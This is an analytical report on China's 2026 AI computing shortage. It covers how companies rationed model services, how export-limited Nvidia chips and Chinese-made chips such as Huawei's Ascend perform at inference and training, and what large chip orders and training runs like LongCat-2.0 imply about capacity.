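By the spring of 2026, several companies could no longer meet demand. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that model developers and cloud companies were slowing services, restricting access and raising prices. The table lists the main cases from Caixin and two later ones. Its details up to April come from an AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with its article, so they are less certain than the article's main finding.

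| Company | What it limited | Who was affected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Sales of its coding subscription, cut to 20% of earlier levels | New subscribers | From January |
| ByteDance | A phone feature of Doubao, switched off | Doubao users | Spring Festival holiday |
| Alibaba Cloud | Its basic coding package, withdrawn from sale; the premium one often sold out | New buyers | From April |
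| Tencent Cloud, Baidu and ByteDance | High-frequency use of cloud services | Heavy users | Periodic quotas, reported in April |
| Moonshot | New Kimi memberships, suspended | New members | From 19 July, until more capacity arrived |
| DeepSeek | Long conversations and long files | Users of its website and app | From 15 November, with no end date given |

Some disruptions were unintentional. DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March, and MiniMax's was sometimes overloaded. Zhipu, which had raised its prices in February and March, refunded subscribers on 13 April.

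Moonshot's suspension followed the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The success of the newly trained model left the company short of inference capacity. Three days after the release, Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of its cluster, according to *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Moonshot closed new memberships and promised to reopen them in batches as new capacity arrived.

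DeepSeek's limits apply to long contexts. From 15 November, users could no longer continue a long conversation that had been inactive for 72 hours, and the service read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. DeepSeek told users that it had insufficient compute, according to 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). Both limits would reduce prefill. After three days the service has probably deleted the conversation's KV cache, so continuing it would mean processing the whole history again. A long file also needs a large amount of prefill before the model can start its answer. DeepSeek could therefore save a lot of computing without restricting short chats. Some users said they would pay for a subscription if it removed the limits.

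Large companies could sometimes add capacity quickly. When Tencent introduced its Hy4 model in WorkBuddy on 4 November, many users reached their quotas on the first day, and Tencent promptly expanded capacity tenfold. Unlike Moonshot, which had to wait for new capacity, Tencent did not need months to obtain the chips. It may have had spare ones or taken them from other work.

Price rises are weaker evidence of a shortage. In April, Gordon (2026) reported in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu were charging more for models and cloud services, and suggested pressure to make money as a reason. Other prices stayed low: in August, a MiniMax engineer said in 第一财经's *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800%* (2026) that the company charged less than a tenth of what some foreign models cost, and that lower prices had increased total usage. A company that is short of chips but still sells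 tokens at very low prices will soon have to limit customers in some other way.

The rationing also had causes other than export controls. On 4 April Anthropic, which can buy chips that Chinese companies can't, stopped letting subscribers use its coding service through outside tools such as OpenClaw, because the tools' heavy token use had made the service unprofitable. Zhipu and Alibaba also sold their coding packages as subscriptions, and a company that charges a fixed monthly fee loses money on a customer who leaves an agent running all day. Caixin also cited a worldwide shortage of advanced chip manufacturing. US restrictions made the shortage worse for Chinese companies, but heavy agent use on flat-fee plans would have caused problems even without those restrictions.

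Rationing is also ambiguous evidence of a shift from training to inference. A company might limit its customers because it had too few chips even after moving every available one to serving, or because it wanted to protect its training runs, and outsiders would see the same limits in both cases. Alibaba's Qwen unit, for example, suspended non-essential work in its own departments over the Spring Festival, and Caixin's digest says in one place that it did so to give priority to training. The rationing does show that some companies lacked enough suitable capacity to meet demand.

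### Why companies serve customers first

Inference brings in money as soon as a customer uses the model. WorkBuddy charges by the token, and its revenue has grown sharply, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026). Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter, and its chief executive, Ma Huateng, credited WorkBuddy and a decision to give more computing power to model services and chip rental. Some customers may train models on the rented chips, however. On Volcano Engine, more than 200 companies were using over a trillion tokens a year by June 2026, double the number at the end of 2025. A provider that can't serve such customers reliably may lose them to a rival, especially one that offers the same models. Tencent's cloud, for example, also sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

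Training takes up chips for weeks or months before it earns anything, and the new model may disappoint or lose its lead soon after release. TechNode reported in August that the time between new models had shrunk from about three months to between four and six weeks. A company with few chips therefore has a strong reason to serve current customers first and delay training with uncertain returns.

But much inference brings in almost no revenue. Doubao's app earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). With over 200 million daily users, that is less than 0.005 yuan per user per day. ByteDance uses chips to serve these users mainly to keep them, hoping to earn more later.

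Even paid services can reduce profits at first. Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, but it would have been 83.3 billion without its new AI products, according to *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用* (乐天, 2026). The 15.2 billion yuan difference presumably includes the cost of developing models as well as serving them. Tencent's management does not expect the pressure from its AI investment to ease markedly until 2028.

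The short life of each model also weakens the case for delaying training. If rivals release something better every few weeks, a company that stops training may soon lose customers. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 processed 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, and within three days Kimi K3 attracted more users than Moonshot could handle. A new model can therefore attract users very quickly, but the company has to commit chips to training it months earlier, without knowing whether it will be good enough to do so.

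## Export-limited Nvidia chips used for inference

In 2024 and early 2025, the most useful Nvidia chip legally sold in China was the H20, which is much better at decode than at training.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US export rules of October 2023. These rules restricted chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, and one of the lower thresholds, which also depended on the chip's area, began at 2,400. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. The rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

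| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte | 295 | 37 | 13% |

The last row is the arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits jobs that need fewer operations per byte than this threshold, and arithmetic limits the rest. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives thresholds of 74 and 590 because it uses 8-bit numbers, which double both chips' arithmetic rates. Tests on a working cluster of 16 H20s reached 89% of the rated arithmetic rate and 81% of the rated bandwidth, so the specifications are a fair guide to actual performance.

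### Decode, prefill and training on an H20

With 16-bit parameters, decode takes about one operation per byte for each user in the batch, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. The table shows decode speeds for a simple model that uses all its parameters for every token, ignoring attention and the KV cache.

| Users in the batch | H20 decode speed relative to H100 |
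|---|---|
| 1 to 37 | 119% |
| 44 | 100% |
| 64 | 69% |
| 128 | 35% |
| 295 or more | 15% |

On these figures, the H20 would be a poor choice for a busy service, but mixture-of-experts models suit it better. Liu analysed a model like DeepSeek's V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips have to fetch nearly all the parameters, but each parameter is used for only about one token in 18. This raises the number of simultaneous requests at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck from 37 to about 670. Attention over a context of 8,000 tokens lowers it to about 225.

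In one common layout, the 16 H20s run out of memory long before that, at about 70 requests, because every chip has to store the whole KV cache. With 64 requests, each decode step needs at least 19.7 milliseconds for reading memory and only 3.0 for arithmetic, so the H20's lower arithmetic speed doesn't slow decoding. The same reads would take 23.5 milliseconds on H100s, and the data would almost fill their 80 GB.

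Another layout divides the cache among the chips and has room for about 644 requests. Liu's figures, scaled up, imply that above about 390 requests arithmetic would take longer than memory reads, although traffic between the chips would become the bottleneck at fewer requests than that.

Liu calculated these serving times from chip specifications and measured communication speeds, and had not yet run the planned serving tests. But Liu cites operators' reports that H20s decode about as fast as top-end chips. One of these reports is from Ant Group and the research group LMSYS, which served a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s with separate layouts for prefill and decode.

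Prefill is far above both chips' thresholds, so the H20's weak arithmetic fully limits its speed. At half their rated speed, 16 H20s need at least 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, and 16 H100s need about 38. A chatbot user would hardly notice the delay, but the operator can process only about four such prompts a second instead of 26, which matters a great deal if customers are running agents or uploading long files. Caching helps by avoiding much of the prefill.

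Pretraining has the same problem. In the earlier illustration, pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 90 days required 3,600 to 8,400 H800s. At the same utilisation, it would require 24,000 to 56,000 H20s. A large company could own that many, but connecting them and keeping them all working would be much harder.

Reinforcement learning falls in between because it is mostly decode. Suppose H100s spend 70% of each step on rollout, limited by memory bandwidth, and 30% on updating the model, limited by arithmetic. The same number of H20s would take about 2.6 times as long per step. If rollout takes 90% of the time instead, the H20s would take about 1.4 times as long. If H20s did the rollout and H100s did the updates, each step in the 70% case would take about 11% less time than if H100s did both.

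### Supply from 2024 to 2026

Chinese companies stockpiled H20s before the US restricted their export. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the restrictions took effect. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect, which the TPP limit had not covered. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy.

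Washington said in July 2025 that it would grant licences after all, but Beijing began to discourage purchases. At the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip. A year later H20s were becoming harder to find, according to a survey of 60 executives reported in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026). The executives worked in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, so their answers are weak evidence of what the hyperscalers still had in stock.

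The H200 would have been a far bigger gain for training. It computes as fast as the H100 and has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, so it suits both training and inference. In January 2026, new US rules allowed exports to China case by case, under strict conditions. About ten Chinese companies obtained US approval to buy H200s, but by June none had received any because Chinese officials, seeking to support domestic chipmakers, had discouraged the sales, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026).

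The immediate obstacle for those ten companies was Beijing's industrial policy. US export controls created the shortage and still bar Nvidia's newer data-centre chips, such as the B300. But China's government turned down chips that could have eased the shortage and been used to train large models.

Nvidia had 55% of China's AI server market in 2025, against 41% for Chinese chip companies, according to IDC figures cited by eWeek. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its share of China's AI data-centre chip market has fallen to effectively nothing. Both could be true, since the 2025 figure includes the large H20 sales before April and Huang was presumably describing current sales. Neither figure includes the older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies still own and use.

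### RTX PRO cards

With the H20 scarce and the H200 stalled, companies turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO cards, designed for professional workstations. US rules are looser for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Position in China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | Scarce; Beijing discourages use |
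| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | US reviews exports case by case |
| RTX PRO 6000D | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | PCIe 5.0 | Discontinued |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 GB/s | PCIe 5.0 | In use |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Presumably PCIe 5.0 | Deliveries due from early 2027 |

The figures for the 5000 come from Nvidia's product page, and those for the 5500 from 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), a report on its launch. All three RTX cards have bandwidths just below 1,400 GB/s, the threshold Reuters reported for the April 2025 restrictions. The unrestricted RTX PRO 6000 has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s.

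Unlike the H20, these cards are limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. Nvidia (2026) rates the RTX PRO 5000 at 2,064 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. At 16 bits and without skipping, the rate should be about 258 trillion, which is 1.7 times the H20's. The card has only a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, so it can do about 190 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. This makes it better suited to prefill than to decode, at least for models that fit on one card or a few.

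*NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists 21,760 general-purpose cores for the 5500, compared with 14,080 for the 5000. If the 5500's arithmetic speed had grown in proportion, its TPP would be about 6,400, so Nvidia has presumably slowed it to stay under 4,800. That limit allows at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

The 5500 should serve small and medium-sized models well. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 GB of the card's 84 GB of memory, leaving 24 GB for KV caches. If the model used 12 billion parameters per token, as Tencent's Hy4 flash does, one card could generate at most about 230 tokens a second for a single user, and more in total for a batch of requests. Operators can also split the card into two isolated 42 GB halves to run separate small models.

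Large models are harder to run on these cards. V4-Pro's parameters alone would fill ten of them, and the cards would have to exchange data for every token over PCIe 5.0, which carries about a seventh as much data as the H20's NVLink. The slow connection is an even greater handicap in a large training run. Matching one H20's memory bandwidth would also take nearly three cards, at a cost of about $33,000.

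Chinese companies showed little interest in the similar RTX PRO 6000D in 2025. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to hopes that Washington would allow more powerful chips, while *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) says buyers thought the card too expensive for its performance. China's internet regulator also reduced demand when, according to press reports, it told large companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering the card. The card's price in China has since doubled. The card itself did not improve, so the change must come from the shortage and from buyers' fading hopes of getting something better.

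### The orders of October 2026

The best-known figures come from a Reuters report of 20 October, published by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5–10% of the quantities requested, and another said it could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

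Several articles repeated these figures without adding evidence. A week earlier, a summary on the website China Money Network had given a lower figure of over two million. 권 adds one order with a named buyer. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 cards and warned that shortages and foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

In early November, a Bloomberg report put China's GPU orders at $70 billion and said that only tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of the total, would arrive over the next few months. Orders may not have grown since October, when six million cards at $11,400 each already came to $68 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* described the $70 billion as a rise from $35 billion, but the smaller sum covered only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

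The delivery estimates are compatible too. One percent of six million is 60,000 cards, which fits "tens of thousands" for the first few months, and 5–10% could be the eventual total. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) reports that Chinese AI laboratories expect the 1% in the coming months.

The orders probably exceed what companies need, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a good reason to ask for too much. The $70 billion, calculated at list price, is also about half of what Rhodium Group expects the companies in its survey to invest in all AI infrastructure in 2026, which is a large share to spend on workstation cards. Most of the cards have not been made yet, and Nvidia has not guaranteed delivery.

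Deliveries of 5–10% would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. At no more than 300 trillion operations a second each, they would add at most 90 to 180 EFLOPS, equal to 4–7% of China's AI computing capacity in July 2026. The first 60,000 would add less than 1%. The card complies with US export rules, so they do not limit deliveries, but two of Reuters' sources expect Nvidia to give much of its manufacturing capacity at the chipmaker TSMC to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. Beijing could reduce deliveries further, as Chinese regulators were examining whether companies needed the cards, according to China Money Network.

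According to Stan, all three of Reuters' sources said the companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference. This is fairly direct evidence about new spending, although it is second-hand and concerns plans. Buying these cards would add inference chips without taking any away from training. Samples were due in December 2026 and commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, so the orders can't explain how companies coped with demand during 2026.

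### What H20 purchases say about training

H20 purchases are weaker evidence of a shift to inference than the RTX orders, because H20s can also train models. They run the same Nvidia software as the H100 and have the same fast links between chips. Companies bought them when nothing better was legally available, so a laboratory that wanted H100s for training and a cloud company that wanted chips for decoding would both have bought H20s. Omdia took their absence from the rental market as a sign that hyperscalers were using them to develop models.

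The companies' other choices suggest that they wanted more raw computing power than they could get. They passed over the 6000D partly because they hoped for a stronger chip, and about ten of them got approval to buy H200s. A company that needed only decode capacity could have settled for more H20s. However, H200s are also better at decode, so applying for them doesn't prove that a company planned to train models.

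A company that owns both H800s and H20s has a strong reason to use the H800s for training and the H20s for inference. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100. If an H20 takes over an H800's decode work at moderate batch sizes, service to users gets no worse, and the company frees for training a chip that does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Buying H20s for inference can therefore increase training capacity. It reduces training capacity only if the company would otherwise have spent the money on better training chips. Nvidia could not legally sell such chips in China from October 2023 until new US rules took effect in January 2026, and as of June 2026 pressure from Beijing had kept out the H200s that those rules allowed.

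## Chinese-made chips used for inference and training

Chinese-made AI chips were first used mainly for inference. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in supporting inference but were struggling with training. Several organisations have now trained models on domestic chips, so buying them does not automatically raise the share of a company's computing capacity used for inference, as it would if the chips could only run inference. The question is how much efficiency organisations lose by training on them.

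### Why inference came first

Serving a large model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models with groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. The delivery company Meituan used about 50,000 Chinese chips to train its LongCat-2.0 model.

A chip failure disrupts training much more than inference because training links far more chips together. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average, and each failure stops the chips that work with it for ten minutes. A training run on 50,000 chips would stop about 27 times a day and lose 19% of its time. If the same chips served users in separate groups of 160, each failure would stop only one of about 310 groups, and the service would lose less than 0.1% of its capacity. A new type of chip with immature software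 probably fails more often, which would make the difference larger. *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* (王, 2026) describes coordination between machines and recovery from errors as the main barrier for clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

Inference also needs less new software than training. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Over 95% of the world's AI models use it, according to IDC figures cited in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (谢, 2026). To move to a non-Nvidia chip, engineers have to replace the CUDA kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention. Inference needs only the forward version of each operation, while training also needs a backward version and software to combine the updates from thousands of chips.

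Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, explained in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that the parameters stay fixed during serving, so engineers can tune the software for one model on one machine. Numerical errors are also easier to contain during serving, because a faulty calculation spoils only one answer. During training, it can damage the parameters and everything the model learns afterwards.

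Moving inference off CUDA took years of work. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) describes a long period in which developers tuned inference software for Nvidia chips and Ascend users had to adapt it themselves. Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said people would use a Chinese chip with 60% of the performance if its software were good.

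### The chipmakers and their customers

Huawei's Ascend line is the best documented of the Chinese chips. Much of what is known about the other chips' customers comes from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), and from Liu and Cao's *As ByteDance spends billions on AI, which Chinese chip start-ups stand to gain?* (2026). The details about Alibaba and Baidu come from Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*.

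| Chip | Known buyers or users | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Serving DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash; training Zhipu's GLM-Image |
| Cambricon | ByteDance | Not specified |
| T-Head | Alibaba, which owns it | Alibaba's own workloads |
| Kunlun | Baidu, which designs it | Baidu's own workloads, probably including training |
| Enflame | Tencent, which has invested in it | Not specified |
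| Iluvatar | ByteDance | Inference for Doubao |
| ByteDance's own chip | ByteDance | Not specified |
| Moore Threads | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Training RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model |

Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to remain so in 2027. The entry for Kunlun, Baidu's own chip, is partly a guess. Baidu has a training platform, Baige, that runs entirely on Chinese hardware and software, so it probably uses Kunlun.

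The buyers of several of these chips are known, but it is unclear whether they use them for training or inference. Counting every Cambricon or Enflame chip as inference capacity would therefore be an assumption, though probably a correct one for most of them, since a chipmaker would want to advertise a training run on a new kind of chip.

### How CloudMatrix384 serves one large model

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 compensates for weaker chips by linking many of them closely. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors in 16 racks. Each 910C combines two identical processors in one package.

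Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, report speeds that imply each chip is rated at about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 750 trillion 16-bit operations. That is 76% of an H100's rating. The whole machine's rating equals that of about 290 H100s.

The links between chips matter because, at every layer, the mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and must get the results back before the next layer can start. In most clusters, chips in the same machine exchange data much faster than chips in different machines. CloudMatrix384 connects all its chips through one network, and bandwidth between machines is less than 3% lower than within one.

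Huawei used this network to run decode for DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 320 processors (160 chips). Each processor holds one expert, so none has to run several in turn and each token arrives sooner. Other chips handle prefill. A shared pool of memory holds the KV caches, and any chip can read from it at about the same speed, so the software can send a request to whichever chip is free.

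The table shows the measured output for prompts or stored contexts of about 4,000 tokens. The last two columns follow from the limits on the time per token.

| Job | Tokens per second per chip | Speed for each user | Most users per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 6,688 | – | – |
| Decode, under 50 ms per token | 1,943 | At least 20 tokens a second | About 97 |
| Decode, under 15 ms per token | 538 | At least 67 tokens a second | About 8 |

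Each user gets text over three times as fast in the last row, but the chip produces 72% less text in total. An operator with too few chips therefore has a reason to keep its answers slow.

Zuo and colleagues compare their system with Nvidia chips by dividing decode speed by rated arithmetic capacity. They report 1.29 decode tokens a second for each trillion operations, more than the published results for the H100 and H800. This measure favors the Ascend chip, because memory bandwidth often limits decode, and a chip with less arithmetic capacity scores higher at the same speed. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 decode tokens a second each, or 0.93 per trillion operations. The Ascend is 38% better by that measure but only 5% faster per chip. Huawei's figure also comes from a controlled test, whereas DeepSeek's is an average from a working service.

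A Chinese chip that roughly matches an H800 at decode is useful for inference, but the equipment around it adds to the cost. Four of the system's 16 racks hold only network switches. Huawei has since introduced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 newer chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, call linking chips at this scale an expensive but workable way to speed up training, and think it does much less to lower the cost of inference per token. If so, the largest Huawei machines may make more sense for training than for inference.

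### Large inference deployments

Zhipu has the largest reported inference cluster of Chinese chips, with about 100,000 of them. The cluster handles all the online traffic of the company's GLM-5.3-Flash model, according to *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (张, 2026), an article on the business site 虎嗅网. Another Zhipu model, which the company first released anonymously as Ox-Alpha, processed 62 trillion tokens on a foreign platform.

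Zhipu's management expects 30 billion yuan to pay for about 100 EFLOPS of new capacity, with 40% for training and research and 60% for inference. This is unusually direct evidence of an AI company's intentions, though it comes from a plan that Zhipu presented to investors without specifying which chips it would use for training. The 60% inference share is close to the even split that Epoch AI's model suggests for a developer with no shortage.

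The plan also gives a rough idea of prices. If Zhipu counts its capacity at 16-bit precision, computing capacity equal to one 910C would cost about 225,000 yuan, and capacity equal to a whole CloudMatrix384 about 87 million yuan. Both figures include whatever else the budget covers.

ByteDance's reported purchase of Iluvatar chips is a clearer case of buying for inference. 谢 wrote in June 2026 that ByteDance planned to buy 50,000 of the chips to run Doubao. A few days earlier, Liu and Cao, citing two unnamed sources, had reported that ByteDance had already bought "tens of thousands" at a favourable price and was talking to other small chipmakers. ByteDance and Iluvatar did not comment.

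On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) gives the company's figures for its production service on the Ascend 950DT. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds for requests averaging about 98,000 input tokens.

Caching explains much of the short wait. DeepSeek's service found 97.2% of its input tokens in the KV cache, so an average request needed prefill for only about 2,800 new tokens. A service with fewer repeated prompts would do far more arithmetic per request, and its users would wait longer.

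DeepSeek also said that each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. A chip that stayed busy all year at that rate would bring in about 1 million yuan. That is revenue before costs, and it assumes enough customers at every hour, but it suggests that serving models on these chips can be profitable.

Other companies can't copy the whole service from the released code. According to Zhong, DeepSeek did not release parts of the software that stores KV caches across machines, coordinates prefill with decode and balances traffic between copies of the model. The caching software matters most because much of the service's speed depends on it.

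The figures also cover only the smaller model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said that a shortage of high-end computing limited the Pro version's output and that the price should fall sharply once Ascend 950 machines shipped in volume. But it raised the price of V4-Pro in August.

Software support does not guarantee a supply of chips. Huawei, T-Head, Moore Threads and other chipmakers announced support for Moonshot's Kimi models as soon as they were published, but Moonshot still had to suspend new memberships in July because it ran out of capacity.

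### LongCat-2.0 and pretraining on Chinese chips

In the same June column, 谢 wrote that Chinese chips could do only odd jobs in training. A week later, on 30 June, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model trained on Chinese chips. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compared the model's size with that of DeepSeek's latest flagship.

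Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the model of that name was pretrained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than for V4-Pro. Meituan says it did the entire training run on "AI ASIC superpods", which are closely linked groups of specialised chips, and never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

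Meituan does not name the chipmaker, but the evidence suggests it is Huawei. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that the team improved error handling in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. This change, along with automatic recovery and the ability to continue with a different number of chips, cut the daily fault rate by more than 70%. The team also wrote operations that give exactly the same result each time, which let it detect faulty calculations.

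The run was probably much less efficient than it would have been on Nvidia chips. 杨 gives a steady speed of over 1 trillion tokens a day, which takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or about 67 trillion operations a second for each of 50,000 chips. If the chips were 910Cs, utilisation was about 9%. If they were the older 910B, which is less than half as fast by 谢's figures, it was about 21%. These estimates assume that the run used the whole cluster, and the true speed may have been somewhat higher than a trillion tokens a day. But Meituan also says that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days", and 2 million would imply a similar speed per chip.

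Meituan needed 50,000 chips, plus software work that began in 2023, to process as many tokens a day as 9,600 to 22,500 H800s could have processed at 15–35% utilisation. It made up for slower and less efficient chips by using more of them, which only a company with a large supply can do.

In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. So Chinese chips can pretrain a large and capable model, although this one did not match the best US models of the time.

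### V4-Pro's post-training on the Ascend 910C

A smaller project achieved much better utilisation. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute worked with Huawei and others to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek had published the model's parameters but was not one of the named partners. 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) reported in June that the project took a month and the run completed more than 1,500 steps without a calculation failure. The run reached 34.9% utilisation and took 27 seconds per step.

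The institute's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes how the team reached 34.22% utilisation, compared with 11.67% using freely available software. In a profile of the run, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. The largest part of this came from combining results when several chips share a layer or each handle part of the data. Passing tokens between experts, which the Huawei network handles well, accounted for 15% of the communication.

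The other problem was attention, the step in which V4-Pro compares each token with a selection of earlier ones. The chips spent most of this step collecting scattered data from memory while their arithmetic units were idle. These operations took about a quarter of the computing time, more than ordinary matrix multiplication and the experts combined. The team changed how it divided the model among chips, moved some work to general-purpose processors and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent's help. Utilisation nearly tripled on the same hardware.

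This shows how much of the gap was due to software, but the project used very little compute compared with pretraining. At 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take just over 11 hours. On 1,000 chips at 34.9% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. The team trained the model on text and worked examples about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The model's average score on tests in that field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The training did not include reinforcement learning, which takes up much of post-training at frontier laboratories.

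### What the utilisation figures mean

张 puts the 910C's utilisation at 30–35% when post-training trillion-parameter models, compared with 40–50% for the H100 in similar work, but cites no source for either range. The 910C range is consistent with the Shenzhen result, which the team reached only after extensive tuning. The H100 range is higher than the 15–35% that Epoch AI assumed for pretraining, so it probably also describes well-tuned Nvidia clusters.

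The useful work a chip does is its utilisation multiplied by its rating. The 910C has the lower rating, so comparing utilisation alone understates the gap.

| | Ascend 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit operations per second | About 750 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Utilisation | 30–35% | 40–50% |
| Useful operations per second | 225–263 trillion | 396–495 trillion |

By these figures, a 910C does 46% to 66% of the training work of an H100. A company would need roughly one and a half to two times as many chips for the same training run, and the larger cluster would have more faults and communication between chips.

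By the same calculation, pretraining V4-Pro in 90 days would take about 4,800 910Cs at the efficiency of the Shenzhen project, or about 19,000 at the speed per chip that LongCat-2.0 appears to have reached. The first number is optimistic because nobody has reported 34% utilisation on a Chinese cluster of tens of thousands of chips. The second may fall as the software matures.

At a Shanghai conference in July, however, several practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on newer Nvidia chips abroad. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) noted in September that the developers of the largest Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had not claimed to train them on Chinese chips. It also cites a report by The Information,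 a US technology publication, that DeepSeek will rely on domestic chips, especially Ascend, for future training.

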